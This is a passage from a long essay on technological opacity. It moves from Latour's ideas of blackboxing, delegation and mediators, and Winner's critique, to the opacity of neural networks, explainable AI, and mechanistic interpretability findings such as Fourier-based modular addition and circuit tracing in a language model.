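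A breakdown moves the projector back up the table. When the light goes out, the lecturer remembers that the case has parts inside (step 6). The technician finds that the only spare bulb does not fit the holder, so the parts are no longer aligned (step 5). Three other lecturers need the hall that afternoon and discover how much they all depend on this one machine (step 4). If nobody can find the right bulb, the lecturer has to reconsider what she wants to do, and perhaps she returns to the board (step 3). The technician may try to interest a supplier in making an old type of bulb (step 2). If the supplier refuses, the lens ends up in a drawer and the lecturer goes back to chalk (step 1). Most repairs end long before step 1, when someone fits a new bulb and closes the case, and within a minute the audience has forgotten the projector again.

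Each part is also a black box with parts of its own. Latour invites his readers to trace everything in the room around them back to the forest or quarry it came from. This search has no natural end. A repairer can stop when the light comes back on, but a historian has to choose which people and things to include.

Latour writes that blackboxing "makes the joint production of actors and artifacts entirely opaque", meaning that it hides how people and things came to depend on one another. The repairers still understand the projector's mechanism, and the lecturer could probably learn it from them in an afternoon. She does not know it because she has had no reason to ask. If opacity means that someone *cannot* understand a system, a working projector is not opaque to her.

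Seeing a machine fail is also not enough to understand it. A lecturer whose projector breaks down learns that it has parts, but needs a technician to find out which one has failed.

### Delegation: the speed bump

Latour considers delegation the most important meaning of mediation, and he uses it to explain why we know so little about the devices around us. His example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers slow down at a sign to avoid endangering students, but at the bump they do it to protect their car's suspension. Latour remarks that many more people respond to the second reason, at least in France. The chancellor, watching from her window, sees the cars slow down and does not mind which reason the drivers have.

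The engineers who installed the speed bump have given a police officer's job to a piece of concrete, which the French call a "sleeping policeman" although it does not look like one. It stays on the road day and night, so the engineers' decision keeps affecting drivers who will never meet them. Latour writes, "I live in the midst of technical delegates." Because no officer is there, drivers cannot argue or ask what the rule is for.

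Delegation also changes the job. A police officer would wave an ambulance through, whereas the bump slows it down like any other vehicle.

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, suggests measuring what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, everyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again, instead of just pushing a door. But people forget to close doors, so a building's owner can hire a porter, who needs pay and supervision every day, or install an automatic door-closer, which needs only occasional maintenance. Latour's example is a door in Paris with a handwritten notice saying that the "groom" (French for a door-closer) was on strike and asking visitors to keep the door closed. Few of them would have thought about the groom's job while it was working.

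### Why makers are slightly surprised

Latour distinguishes intermediaries, which pass on their input unchanged, from mediators, which add to it or alter it. Anyone who knows what goes into an intermediary therefore knows what comes out. A courier who delivers a sealed letter is an intermediary, while an interpreter who has to choose the words is a mediator.

The working projector is a mediator because it changes the lecture. The speaker has to prepare her sheets in advance, and she may go faster than if she had to write everything on a board. But people treat the projector as an intermediary, because the screen shows the same picture as the sheet, and blackboxing makes this mistake easy.

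So makers do not completely control what they make. "I am always slightly surprised by what I do," Latour writes, and he thinks architects, cooks and novelists would say the same. Even a programmer is surprised by her program after writing two thousand lines of it. The materials contribute something the maker did not, just as an experiment yields slightly more than the scientist put into it.

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the chapter with the gun and the projector, Latour rejects both the view that people are masters who impose their will on passive matter and the view, which he finds in the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that technology has become the master. The word "slightly" matters because a carpenter who sets out to make a table does normally end up with one.

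The evidence for this is mostly what makers say about their work, and some of their surprises have more ordinary explanations. The programmer may have forgotten line 300 by the time she writes line 1,900. Latour's claim is stronger, since it implies that even a maker with a perfect memory would be surprised.

The surprise also differs from blackboxing. When a black box closes, users no longer see things its makers knew. A maker surprised by her own work has found something she never knew, and this may happen before anyone has closed the box.

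### The price of success

Latour states the paradox in the glossary of *Pandora's Hope*: "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become." When a machine runs well or scientists settle a fact, people need to attend only to what goes in and what comes out, until a failure draws their attention to the inside.

*Science in Action* adds that a black box needs more people as it gets blacker. George Eastman sold his Kodak camera by promising that customers only had to push the button and the company would do the rest. The rest included making long strips of celluloid film, getting the coating to stick and running a large commercial network. Customers saw none of this work, but the camera was useless without it. Latour points out that anyone who has lived in a poor country, or used a newly developed machine, knows how many people it takes to keep a simple device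 going.

When these people are out of sight, the device seems to spread by its own power. Latour calls this account the diffusion model. In it, Rudolf Diesel had the idea for an engine, the engine spread because it was good, and "society" is mentioned only to explain why some people resisted it. In Latour's version, the engine began as a sketch in a patent and went through blueprints and prototypes. Its design changed each time more people took it up, so much that they argued about whose engine it was. Until about 1914, customers could not buy one without bringing mechanics and patent lawyers along. Even then, they had to feed it oil, cool it and overhaul it.

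The paradox is convincing as a claim about attention, but less so as a claim about knowledge. A successful engine creates a demand for manuals, courses and mechanics, so far more people understand diesel engines now than when only a few workshops had one. Success increases the number of people who don't need to know how a technology works, but it usually also increases the number who do know. It can also give a rival a reason to open the black box, as when West took the VAX apart because it was selling so well. Latour acknowledges that few competitors had the resources to build a new computer of their own after such an inspection.

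### Winner's objection

The political theorist Langdon Winner complained that scholars who studied technology in this style had opened the black box and found it empty. He made the complaint in a presidential speech and published it in 1993, as AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* records. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, divides it into four criticisms:

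- These scholars study how people develop a technology and neglect what it does to society afterwards.
- They follow the groups that helped to shape it and overlook those who had to live with it but had no say.
- They concentrate on what these groups did and miss deeper cultural and social causes, as well as effects that technology has of its own accord.
- They avoid moral and political judgements.

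Winner was mainly criticising a related school, which explains technologies as the result of negotiations between social groups. But Brey thinks most of his criticisms also apply to actor-network theory, which Latour developed with Michel Callon and John Law and which treats both people and things as actors.

Latour's essay about doors shows what Winner had in mind. Latour mentions that automatic door-closers put thousands of porters out of work, but he doesn't discuss what happened to them, which Winner would want to know. Latour instead asks whether the machines have really replaced the porters, and then discusses the skills that engineers have to build into a door.

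Brey replies that most of these criticisms concern what such studies leave out, not whether their explanations are correct. A historian can explain how the Eclipse came about without judging its effects on society. Only the criticism about deeper causes challenges the explanations. This defence works better for the historian than for Latour, who also wants to say how responsibility for a killing should be shared. He can hardly do that without considering consequences and power.

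### Opening the box without debunking what is inside

Latour's account of delegation partly answers Winner. In the essay on doors, he writes that we have delegated "values, duties, and ethics" to machines, as well as force. His car sounds an alarm until he fastens his seat belt, and he asks whether the morality is in him or in the car. Regular users of a building learn to keep their distance from a door with a strong spring, while visitors get a bloody nose. Latour calls this discrimination and says that such devices take over the selective attitudes of the people who engineered them.

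Latour and the sociologist Madeleine Akrich use the word "script" for the expectations about users that designers build into a device. Brey considers this one of the ways the field changed after Winner's criticism, because studying scripts can reveal whom a design excludes. Such studies therefore address some of the consequences and people that Winner found missing, but they don't prescribe a response. An engineer could read about the spring and design a gentler door, or decide that visitors do not matter.

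*Pandora's Hope* is more openly political. Latour asks how many humans and nonhumans a community should take into account, and what they are prepared to sacrifice to live together. He also rejects the idea that opening a black box means exposing a fraud. He retells part of an Indian novel in which a man called Jagannath gets people whom his society treats as untouchable to touch his family's sacred stone, to prove that it is only a stone. The result horrifies him, and he feels that he has destroyed his own humanity and theirs. In Latour's reading, Jagannath's aunt and the priest had always known it was a stone. It mattered because of the life people had built around it, which Jagannath damaged.

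Latour applies the lesson to science. He argues that a scientific fact is real because people constructed it, or in his words, "it is because it is constructed that it is so very real". A critic who discovers how much negotiation and expense went into making the fact may instead conclude that people made it up. Watson and Crick, for example, were desperate to beat the chemist Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA. When Pauling proposed a faulty model, Watson reckoned that they had at most six weeks before Pauling would be working on DNA full time again. This race is no reason to doubt the structure they proposed, which has since withstood many tests.

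Five years later, Latour (2004) questioned his own work in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, asking whether scholars should add "fresh ruins" to a world already full of wars. The blog post *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011) quotes him wondering whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies, and describes his concern that conspiracy theorists had taken over its ideas. If every fact has a history of interests and disputes, someone who dislikes a finding about the climate can recount that history without assessing the finding itself. Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, reads the essay as an example of the self-criticism that sociologists of science expect of one another. *Pandora's Hope* had already denied that science studies aimed to debunk, so the essay was not a complete reversal.

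Latour's alternative was to study "matters of concern" instead of "matters of fact". A matter of fact is a finished black box, which people can only accept or doubt. In his abstract of the essay, Latour warns that someone who merely doubts such facts gives up the possibility of proving anything. To treat the speed bump as a matter of concern, one would bring the engineers, the chancellor, the students and the ambulance crews back into the account and ask what each has at stake. The purpose would be to understand what the bump depends on and whom it affects, not to show that it is "really" an instrument of the chancellor's power.

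This goes some way towards Winner's position, because it accepts that opening the box is not an end in itself. But Winner wanted scholars to make more political judgements, while Latour wanted them to do less unmasking. We cannot decide whether the students' safety is worth the ambulance's delay just by listing everyone with a stake in the speed bump. Other scholars objected that Latour had given up on critique too soon. *Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a later paper on discourse research that borrows his title, argues that critical perspectives can still affect society if they rest on precise empirical work.

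Brey had already noticed that any side can use studies of how people construct technology. Some scholars hoped to help weaker groups by showing that a technology could have turned out differently. Brey finds no convincing evidence that these studies helped such groups, and he cites examples Sheila Jasanoff collected of powerful actors using them for their own ends. He suggests that scholars who want a political analysis should openly take the side of the less privileged. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, combines the two approaches, studying particular designs and the public controversies they provoke as part of a political philosophy of technology. For the speed bump, this would mean asking who had a say in putting it there, and whether they included the people who have to wait longer for an ambulance.

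## Whether neural networks bear Latour out

Latour's evidence that makers are slightly surprised by what they make came mostly from makers' own remarks. The sociologist Andrei Kuznetsov (2020) thinks neural networks provide better evidence. In *Туманности нейросетей* ("Neural Network Nebulae"), he argues that they visibly confirm what Latour had to argue for using doors and projectors, that people can build a whole machine and still find it opaque. This was a bold thesis thirty years ago, but by 2014 people at Netflix were talking openly about their surprise at what their own genre-generating algorithms did.

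### Looking through a device

People commonly think of a device in one of three ways. Some see it as applied science: a turbine embodies laws of nature, and a machine that fails must have gone against them. Others see it as a neutral tool, like a knife, which can prepare food or injure people depending on who holds it. Others think a device carries its designers' values. The best-known example is Langdon Winner's story about Robert Moses, who is supposed to have built the bridges on Long Island so low that white car owners could drive under them to the beach but Black bus passengers could not.

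Kuznetsov points out that these views, which seem to disagree about whether technology is neutral, all treat the device as a faithful conduit. They differ only over what passes through it, whether laws of nature, the user's wishes or the designer's politics. Someone who holds one of these views soon stops examining the device and attends only to what it transmits, which seems more real. The story about Moses turned out to be factually wrong, but Kuznetsov's main complaint is that it assumes the bridges did exactly what Moses wanted.

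Latour treats devices as mediators, which alter what people put into them. He also describes a design as a series of responses to obstacles. His door-closer, for instance, has a damper because the spring alone would slam the door in people's faces. Each addition deals with a different problem, so the finished door doesn't reflect a single, consistent set of intentions.

One of Kuznetsov's neural network examples is Google's photo service, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Its developers did not understand why. No law of nature required this, no user had asked for it, and presumably nobody at Google wanted it. But someone who thinks that devices carry their designers' values has a good answer. If developers do not check how their software treats Black faces, the result reflects their priorities, even if unintended. Kuznetsov's criticism therefore works better against the idea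 that devices carry out their designers' intentions than against the idea that they reflect what designers cared about.

### Rules that follow practice

Kuznetsov's evidence from older technologies begins with accidents. In 1988, Brian Wynne, who studied technological risk, described how experts and officials assure the public that everything is under control, then say after a disaster that it was never realistic to expect a complex system to be free of risk.

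The public inquiries that follow reveal how people had been running the system. Operators keep meeting situations that the rulebook does not cover, so they invent new rules, change old ones and redefine what counts as normal. In Wynne's account, the official rules follow practice more than they guide it. Such improvising can itself cause accidents, because operators who adapt one part of a system to local needs can't easily tell whether the change will conflict with another part, perhaps after years of trouble-free running.

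Software can also become hard to explain, even though programmers write down every rule. The software engineer Joel Spolsky observed in 2000 that programmers constantly want to throw old code away and start again. They complain, for instance, about a function that only has to display a window but has grown to two pages of additions that nobody can explain. According to Spolsky, the additions are bug fixes. Each bug may have taken weeks of real use to discover and days to reproduce, even if the fix was only a couple of characters long. A programmer who starts again loses the knowledge contained in those fixes.

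The programmer Ellen Ullman made a similar observation about large systems in 1997, which *Algorithmic Regimes* (Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, 2024) quotes in its introduction. She wrote that as programmers come and go, the system keeps running and doing useful work, but "no one individual completely understands how".

With neural networks, people no longer write the rules. Driving, for example, involves too many situations for programmers to cover with explicit instructions. Kuznetsov quotes a 2012 magazine article about Google's self-driving cars, which had recorded everything around them over 200,000 miles so that algorithms could derive the rules from the data. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, said that data could make better rules.

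The word "rule" changes its meaning across these cases, so the progression is less steady than it looks. An operator who invents a rule can tell an inspector what it is. A programmer who adds a line of code has a reason, which a diligent colleague might find in an old bug report. When a network learns to brake for pedestrians, training adjusts its weights, and "brake for pedestrians" is an observer's summary of the result rather than a rule anyone adopted. Much old code was written for reasons people have since forgotten, but nobody ever had a reason for giving a trained network's weight its particular value.

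### When the makers cannot see in either

For sociologists of technology, opening a black box meant recovering the history of a device that people had come to take for granted. Kuznetsov says that this often had an element of exposure, because researchers' explanations gave more weight to the circumstances in which engineers had made the device than to the device itself. Engineers tended to see this as an attack.

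Researchers also used the idea of the black box to decide where to stop investigating. Since every device contains other devices, nobody can investigate them all. Latour's rule was to leave a component closed if everyone involved took it for granted, because its history could not explain why they disagreed about anything else.

This changes when engineers themselves complain that they cannot see inside. A sociologist who interviews them about budgets and rivalries may learn why a company built a network, but not why the network gives a particular answer. Kuznetsov accepts that demands to open the box make sense in some cases, such as when a company keeps its code secret. But he doubts that historical and sociological methods can open a neural network, or that looking inside would be enough to hold anyone to account.

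For the second doubt he relies on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, which sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Three of them matter most to Kuznetsov. People can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves, which they may have to learn by interacting with it. Developers often cannot say how a complex system works or which of its parts are essential. And if a system keeps changing and depends on its surroundings, there is no single thing to inspect. Ananny and Crawford therefore propose looking *across* a system, at all the people and machines that make it work, instead of inside it.

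In "Reassembling the Black Box of Machine Learning", their chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes*, Juliane Jarke and Hendrik Heuer describe a system of Austria's Public Employment Service. It predicts a jobseeker's chances of finding work from information such as age, gender, childcare responsibilities, disability and previous occupation, and the prediction affects who gets support for training. The system uses logistic regression, a statistical method from 1958, and the service has openly documented the data, so anyone can see that the model is biased against women, older people, carers and migrants.

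Outsiders cannot see what caseworkers do with the predictions. Caseworkers in one office may be free to ignore a prediction they disagree with, while those in another may have to fill in a long form justifying the decision to a superior. The same score could have very different effects in the two offices, and studying the formula would not reveal the difference.

Looking inside was easy here because the model is simple. If the service used a large neural network, an investigator could still find out about the forms by looking across the system, but would not learn why a particular jobseeker had received a low score. Longo and Kudina compare the wish to look inside with Plato's distrust of appearances and his search for a truer reality behind them. The comparison may fit some critics of technology companies, but a developer who wants to repair a faulty score has a more practical reason to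 look.

### If every technology surprises its makers

If every technology surprises its makers, surprise cannot explain why networks are harder to understand than projectors. But Kuznetsov did not set out to explain this. He thinks networks make a general feature of technology easy to see, and he borrows his account of their special difficulty from Burrell, who attributes it to a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning.

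But this defence limits how much networks can support Latour's claim. Someone who thinks technology surprises people only when it is very complicated would also expect networks to be surprising. Simple devices would be a better test, since the claim covers them too. Kuznetsov also chose examples in which something surprising had happened, and many devices do just what their makers expected.

Jarke and Heuer suggest the more useful approach of asking where a surprise comes from. They distinguish three black boxes: the data, the algorithm and trained model, and the system in use. Their most striking example is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang used about 1,800 photographs and reported an accuracy of 89.51%.

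Bergstrom and West proposed that the network had probably learned to tell one kind of photograph from another, rather than to detect criminality in faces. The police had supplied photographs of unsmiling people in harsh light, while the other pictures came from the internet, and many showed well-lit people with retouched skin. Nobody needed to read the network's weights to work this out. Some of the surprising results that networks produce can therefore be explained by the kind of investigation Latour recommends, which traces a device back to the people and materials behind it. Burrell's digit recogniser is harder to explain this way, because knowing where its images came from and what it was for does not make its weights readable.

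### Whether there is anything to translate

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi explains the difference without relying on surprise. In *Beyond Human* (2020), she agrees that all technologies are black boxes to some extent, even a door handle, since people can open a door without knowing how the handle works. But she argues that deep learning is a black box first of all for technical reasons, and that it conceals how the system makes decisions.

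Fazi's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. An earlier version had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, played against itself and exceeded human ability within days. Fazi also discusses the recognition of handwritten digits. As in Burrell's example, the network does not use the shapes that a person would look for.

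Fazi calls human and computational abstraction *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common standard of measurement. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories in 1962. Fazi argues that people can communicate abstractions only if they have some experience in common, and that humans and computers have none. Researchers who try to make AI explain itself may therefore find that "there is nothing to translate".

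The exclusive-or network is a problem for this argument. It shares no experience with us, but we can see that its second hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on. Fazi could object that a person chose those weights with human concepts in mind. But if training had produced the same nine numbers, the unit would be just as easy to understand. A lack of shared experience therefore cannot be enough to make a network's abstractions inaccessible to us.

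Fazi herself notes Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. English-speaking Go players use the Japanese word *aji* for the possibilities left in a group of stones that looks lost. English has no exact equivalent, but beginners learn the word from examples. People might likewise learn from examples what a unit in a network responds to, even if they had no word for it beforehand. Fazi accepts that incommensurable things can be interpreted and compared, though with difficulty. Her argument is a good reason not to expect every feature of a network to match a familiar concept, but it does not show that we cannot learn new concepts.

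### Opaque before anyone could settle a dispute

For Latour, something becomes a black box when the dispute over it ends, as the structure of DNA did. A neural network is already opaque when training ends, even if its developers still disagree about whether it works.

Jarke and Heuer help to answer this objection by looking further back, to the training data. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures that developers have used to train many image-recognition systems. Denton and colleagues traced its history in 2021. Its makers took about 20,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and 49,000 online workers in 167 countries assigned pictures to them. The categories included "bad person", though a photograph can't show whether someone is bad. Many of the pictures came from social networking sites and reflected what people there liked to photograph.

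All of these choices were open to dispute, but as ImageNet became a standard resource, developers stopped asking about them and treated the collection as neutral scientific material. This is blackboxing as Latour describes it, and it has already happened when someone downloads the collection to train a network. Software libraries are similar, because they let programmers use other people's code without thinking about every detail.

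So Latour is right about much of what surrounds a network. But even if a developer knew the reason for every category in ImageNet, the weights of a network trained on it would be just as unreadable. Blackboxing and opacity can occur together, as they do in a photo app that millions of people use without thinking about how it works. They can also occur separately: a working projector is blackboxed even though a technician can explain it, and a newly trained network may baffle researchers even though no one takes it for granted yet.

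Another reply is that whether a box was ever open depends on who is looking. Jarke and Heuer recall John Law's study of the navigation system that scientists developed for Portuguese ships in the late fifteenth century. A navigator entered the position of the sun and obtained the position of the ship without needing to know the astronomy, so the system was closed to him from the start. The scientists could not see how sailors would come to use it, and the Indigenous peoples whom the ships reached suffered the consequences of an enterprise whose workings they could not know.

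This answers the objection for users, who receive a neural network closed, just as the navigators received their system. But some people in Portugal understood the astronomy, while a network's weights may be obscure to everyone, including the people who trained it.

### No earlier state to return to

A technician can take a projector apart into a lens, a lamp and a case, each of which somebody designed for a purpose. Running a network's training backwards would lead only to its initial weights, which are usually random numbers, so there was no earlier stage at which someone understood the parts.

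Latour later wrote about keeping "the reversibility of foldings". By a fold he meant the way a technology brings together people, places and times that were previously apart. The risk-scoring program COMPAS, for example, combines 135 pieces of information from criminal records, a questionnaire and population records. Jarke and Heuer adopt the information-systems scholar Lucas Introna's reading of Latour's phrase. For Introna, reversibility means maintaining conditions in which people can reopen a question, rather than going back to some imagined original position.

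One way to do this is to write a datasheet, as Gebru and colleagues proposed for data sets. The people who assemble the data record why they did so, what the data contain, how they collected them and what others should use them for. A datasheet for the toy loan network could state which years the repayment records came from, who drew up the list of postcodes and what counted as a failure to repay. The examiner could then ask whether the postcodes should be there, without needing to find anyone who had once understood the weights.

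This is a good answer for decisions that people made, because they can write down their reasons, but it does not work for the weights, which nobody chose. Jarke and Heuer have changed what "reversible" means, and the objection still stands in the original sense of the word.

Even if nobody designed a network's inner workings, understanding them isn't impossible in principle. Nobody designed the human heart either, but anatomists took it apart and worked out what its valves do. If no one understood an earlier state of the network, researchers have to discover its working parts instead of recovering them, which may be much harder than repairing a projector.

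### Simondon's open machine

In *Openness and Closure*, the philosophers of technology Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) base their case for explainable AI on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who published *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 1958. They are less interested in whether anyone ever understood a machine than in whether people can take part in how it works.

Simondon complained that people treated works of art as culture and machines as mere utensils. They saw machines as either wonders or threats because they did not understand them. He called this *technical alienation* and thought it went deeper than the question of who owns the factory. A worker who sees only what goes into a machine and what comes out has no part in inventing or improving it. Simondon's remedy was a technical culture in which children would learn what self-regulation is, as they learn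 mathematical theorems.

Simondon also wanted machines to be *open*, with some of their behaviour left undetermined so that people can adjust, repair and extend them. A closed machine runs automatically and is hard even for an expert to modify. People discover the parts of Latour's projector when it breaks down, whereas Simondon wanted people to know and work with a machine's parts while it was running.

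He thought we should judge machines in operation, too. A ramjet engine performs poorly on the ground but very well at high speed, when the air rushing into it does part of the work. This advice applies to neural networks, even one as small as the exclusive-or network.

Morato and colleagues apply these ideas to a bank's credit system. An explainable system would show an applicant which factors affected her score and let her try out changes. It would also show where the bank obtained the data and how it weighed them. She might then negotiate with the bank, join other customers in demanding new rules, or question whether the bank should automate such decisions at all. The explanation could also cover things the model's weights don't represent, such as the energy the system uses and the workers who maintain it.

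This is an attractive picture, but Morato and colleagues acknowledge that current systems fall far short of it. Most methods of explanation do not let users change anything, and platforms try to stop people from "gaming the system". An explanation may also mystify someone who lacks the education to use it. Explainable AI is supposed to encourage technical culture, but people may need some of that culture before they ask for explainable AI.

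In one of Morato and colleagues' examples, someone asked ChatGPT how it had counted the days between two dates, and it displayed some lines of Python code. They think that this undermines the illusion that the program thinks like a human, though they doubt that most users would find it explanatory. But even a user who understood every line would learn only how to subtract one date from another, not how the network came to write the code.

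*Modularity* is the most difficult requirement to meet. Simondon wanted machines to have parts that people could separate and replace, like a projector's bulb. Morato and colleagues see a step towards this when developers make a model's instructions and the sources of its learning explicit. A bank can replace its data or change the threshold at which it refuses a loan, but replacing part of a trained network is harder.

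The two small exclusive-or networks show why. The first has hidden units h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose a repairer replaces h2 with a unit from the second network, max(0, x2 − x1). For the input (0,1) the output is now −1 instead of 1, and for (1,1) it is 2 instead of 0. Both units worked in their original networks, but each depended on the weights around it. Projector bulbs are interchangeable because manufacturers agreed on standard sockets, but ordinary training does not make hidden units conform to a standard. For now, the applicant and her allies have a better chance of changing the bank's data, threshold and procedures than of repairing the network.

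## What looking inside networks has shown

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for working parts inside a trained network, then change or remove a part to check what it does. Their results are evidence about whether opacity comes from the network or from how it is described. A new description leaves every weight unchanged, so if it makes the network understandable, the weights alone cannot have made it opaque.

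### Addition as rotation

The best-understood example is a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The main network had about 226,000 weights, with one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by 512 hidden units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

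Nanda and colleagues found a pattern in those weights by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. Without the transform, nothing in a list of the weights suggests addition. The weights through which the 113 possible inputs enter the network consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five.

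One can picture each frequency as a dial. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns the dial by 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees. The number 100 therefore leaves the dial at 140.2 degrees, after twelve full turns, and 50 leaves it at 70.1 degrees, after six. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

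- cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864
- sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, the dial's angle for the number 37. To find the answer, the network gives every candidate c, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). It can compute this from the two results above, because cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C. The score is 1 for 37 and 0.712 for 38.

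One dial is not enough to single out 37, however. The number 45 scores 0.998, because the eight steps of 44.6 degrees from 37 to 45 make almost a full circle. The other four frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) turn their dials by different amounts, so if all five count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works this way. A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single frequency. Replacing those units' values with the formula's raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they deleted everything from the output scores except the parts at the five frequencies, the error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the sines and cosines from what the hidden units passed on, the network did worse than random guessing.

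The new description also helped to explain grokking, the delayed improvement on new examples that Stein and Raidl cite as a puzzle of training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually developed the rotations but still failed on new sums. Then weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and performance on new sums rose sharply. The improvement looked sudden, but the rotations behind it had been developing for thousands of passes. Nanda and colleagues still had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

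### Are small networks ever opaque?

Søgaard conjectures that no small model has prediction opacity. It is hard to say whether the addition network counts as small, since it has nearly three times as many weights as the digit-reading network described earlier. If it is small, it may be a counterexample, because experts could not explain its answers until they had done a great deal of work by hand. That depends on how long an "inspection" may take. If it is large, it shows that a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can have an explanation that fits on a page.

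*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent opacity of a network that multiplies modulo a prime to the choice of Fourier transform. Under the usual transform, which suits addition, the network's weights contain waves at all frequencies instead of a handful. This made the network look like a better counterexample, because it suggested a less interpretable method than the addition network's. A transform built for multiplication reduces the same weights to a few frequencies and sorts the hidden units into clear groups.

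The network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The remainders repeat every six powers, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is 3¹, or 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. After converting the numbers to exponents, the network can add them with dials.

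This is as close to a controlled experiment as the debate is likely to get, because the weights were the same under both transforms and only one transform made the network readable. The result also weakens Fazi's argument that there may be "nothing to translate" between human and machine abstractions. Nobody taught these networks trigonometry or logarithms, yet mathematicians could describe what they do in existing terms.

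Both networks perform tasks that mathematicians had long understood, so researchers had a good idea of where to look. We do not know whether a network that recognises wolves or writes an apology has a similar description.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

A language model has no single task and no textbook formula to compare it with. Its individual hidden units, called neurons, also often respond to things that seem unrelated. One explanation, *superposition*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several of them.

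Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by building a second model to stand in for part of the first. It replaces the neurons with a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and training makes the features reproduce the neurons' effects as closely as possible. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic had released in October 2024. They worked on one prompt at a time:

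1. They recorded which features the prompt activated, and labelled them by looking at other texts that activate them.
2. They added "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copied the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They dropped the minor contributions and grouped features with related meanings.
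5. They tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

The calculation multiplies a feature's activation by the weight that connects it to the next feature. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, h1 has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 2 to the output. The other unit, h2, has an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −2, and the total is 0. The diagrams for Claude contain a great many such contributions.

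When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely entirely on the route through Texas.

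The model's method of adding 36 and 59 was more surprising. One path estimated the answer as "near 92". Another used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest such number to 92. The same feature was active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

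Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successes they published explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One gap was attention, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later began to address in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Interpreting the diagram for one prompt can also take an experienced person about two hours, according to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). That paper's automated method produces simpler diagrams, but in tests on five prompts only 54% of the influence running from input to output passed through features rather than error nodes.

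### How far coverage has grown

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons because they seemed too tangled to read. In 2026 several researchers argued that this was a mistake. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's own neurons give as sparse a description as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a common type of stand-in model. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that traces circuits through neurons, groups the neurons and describes each group in words.

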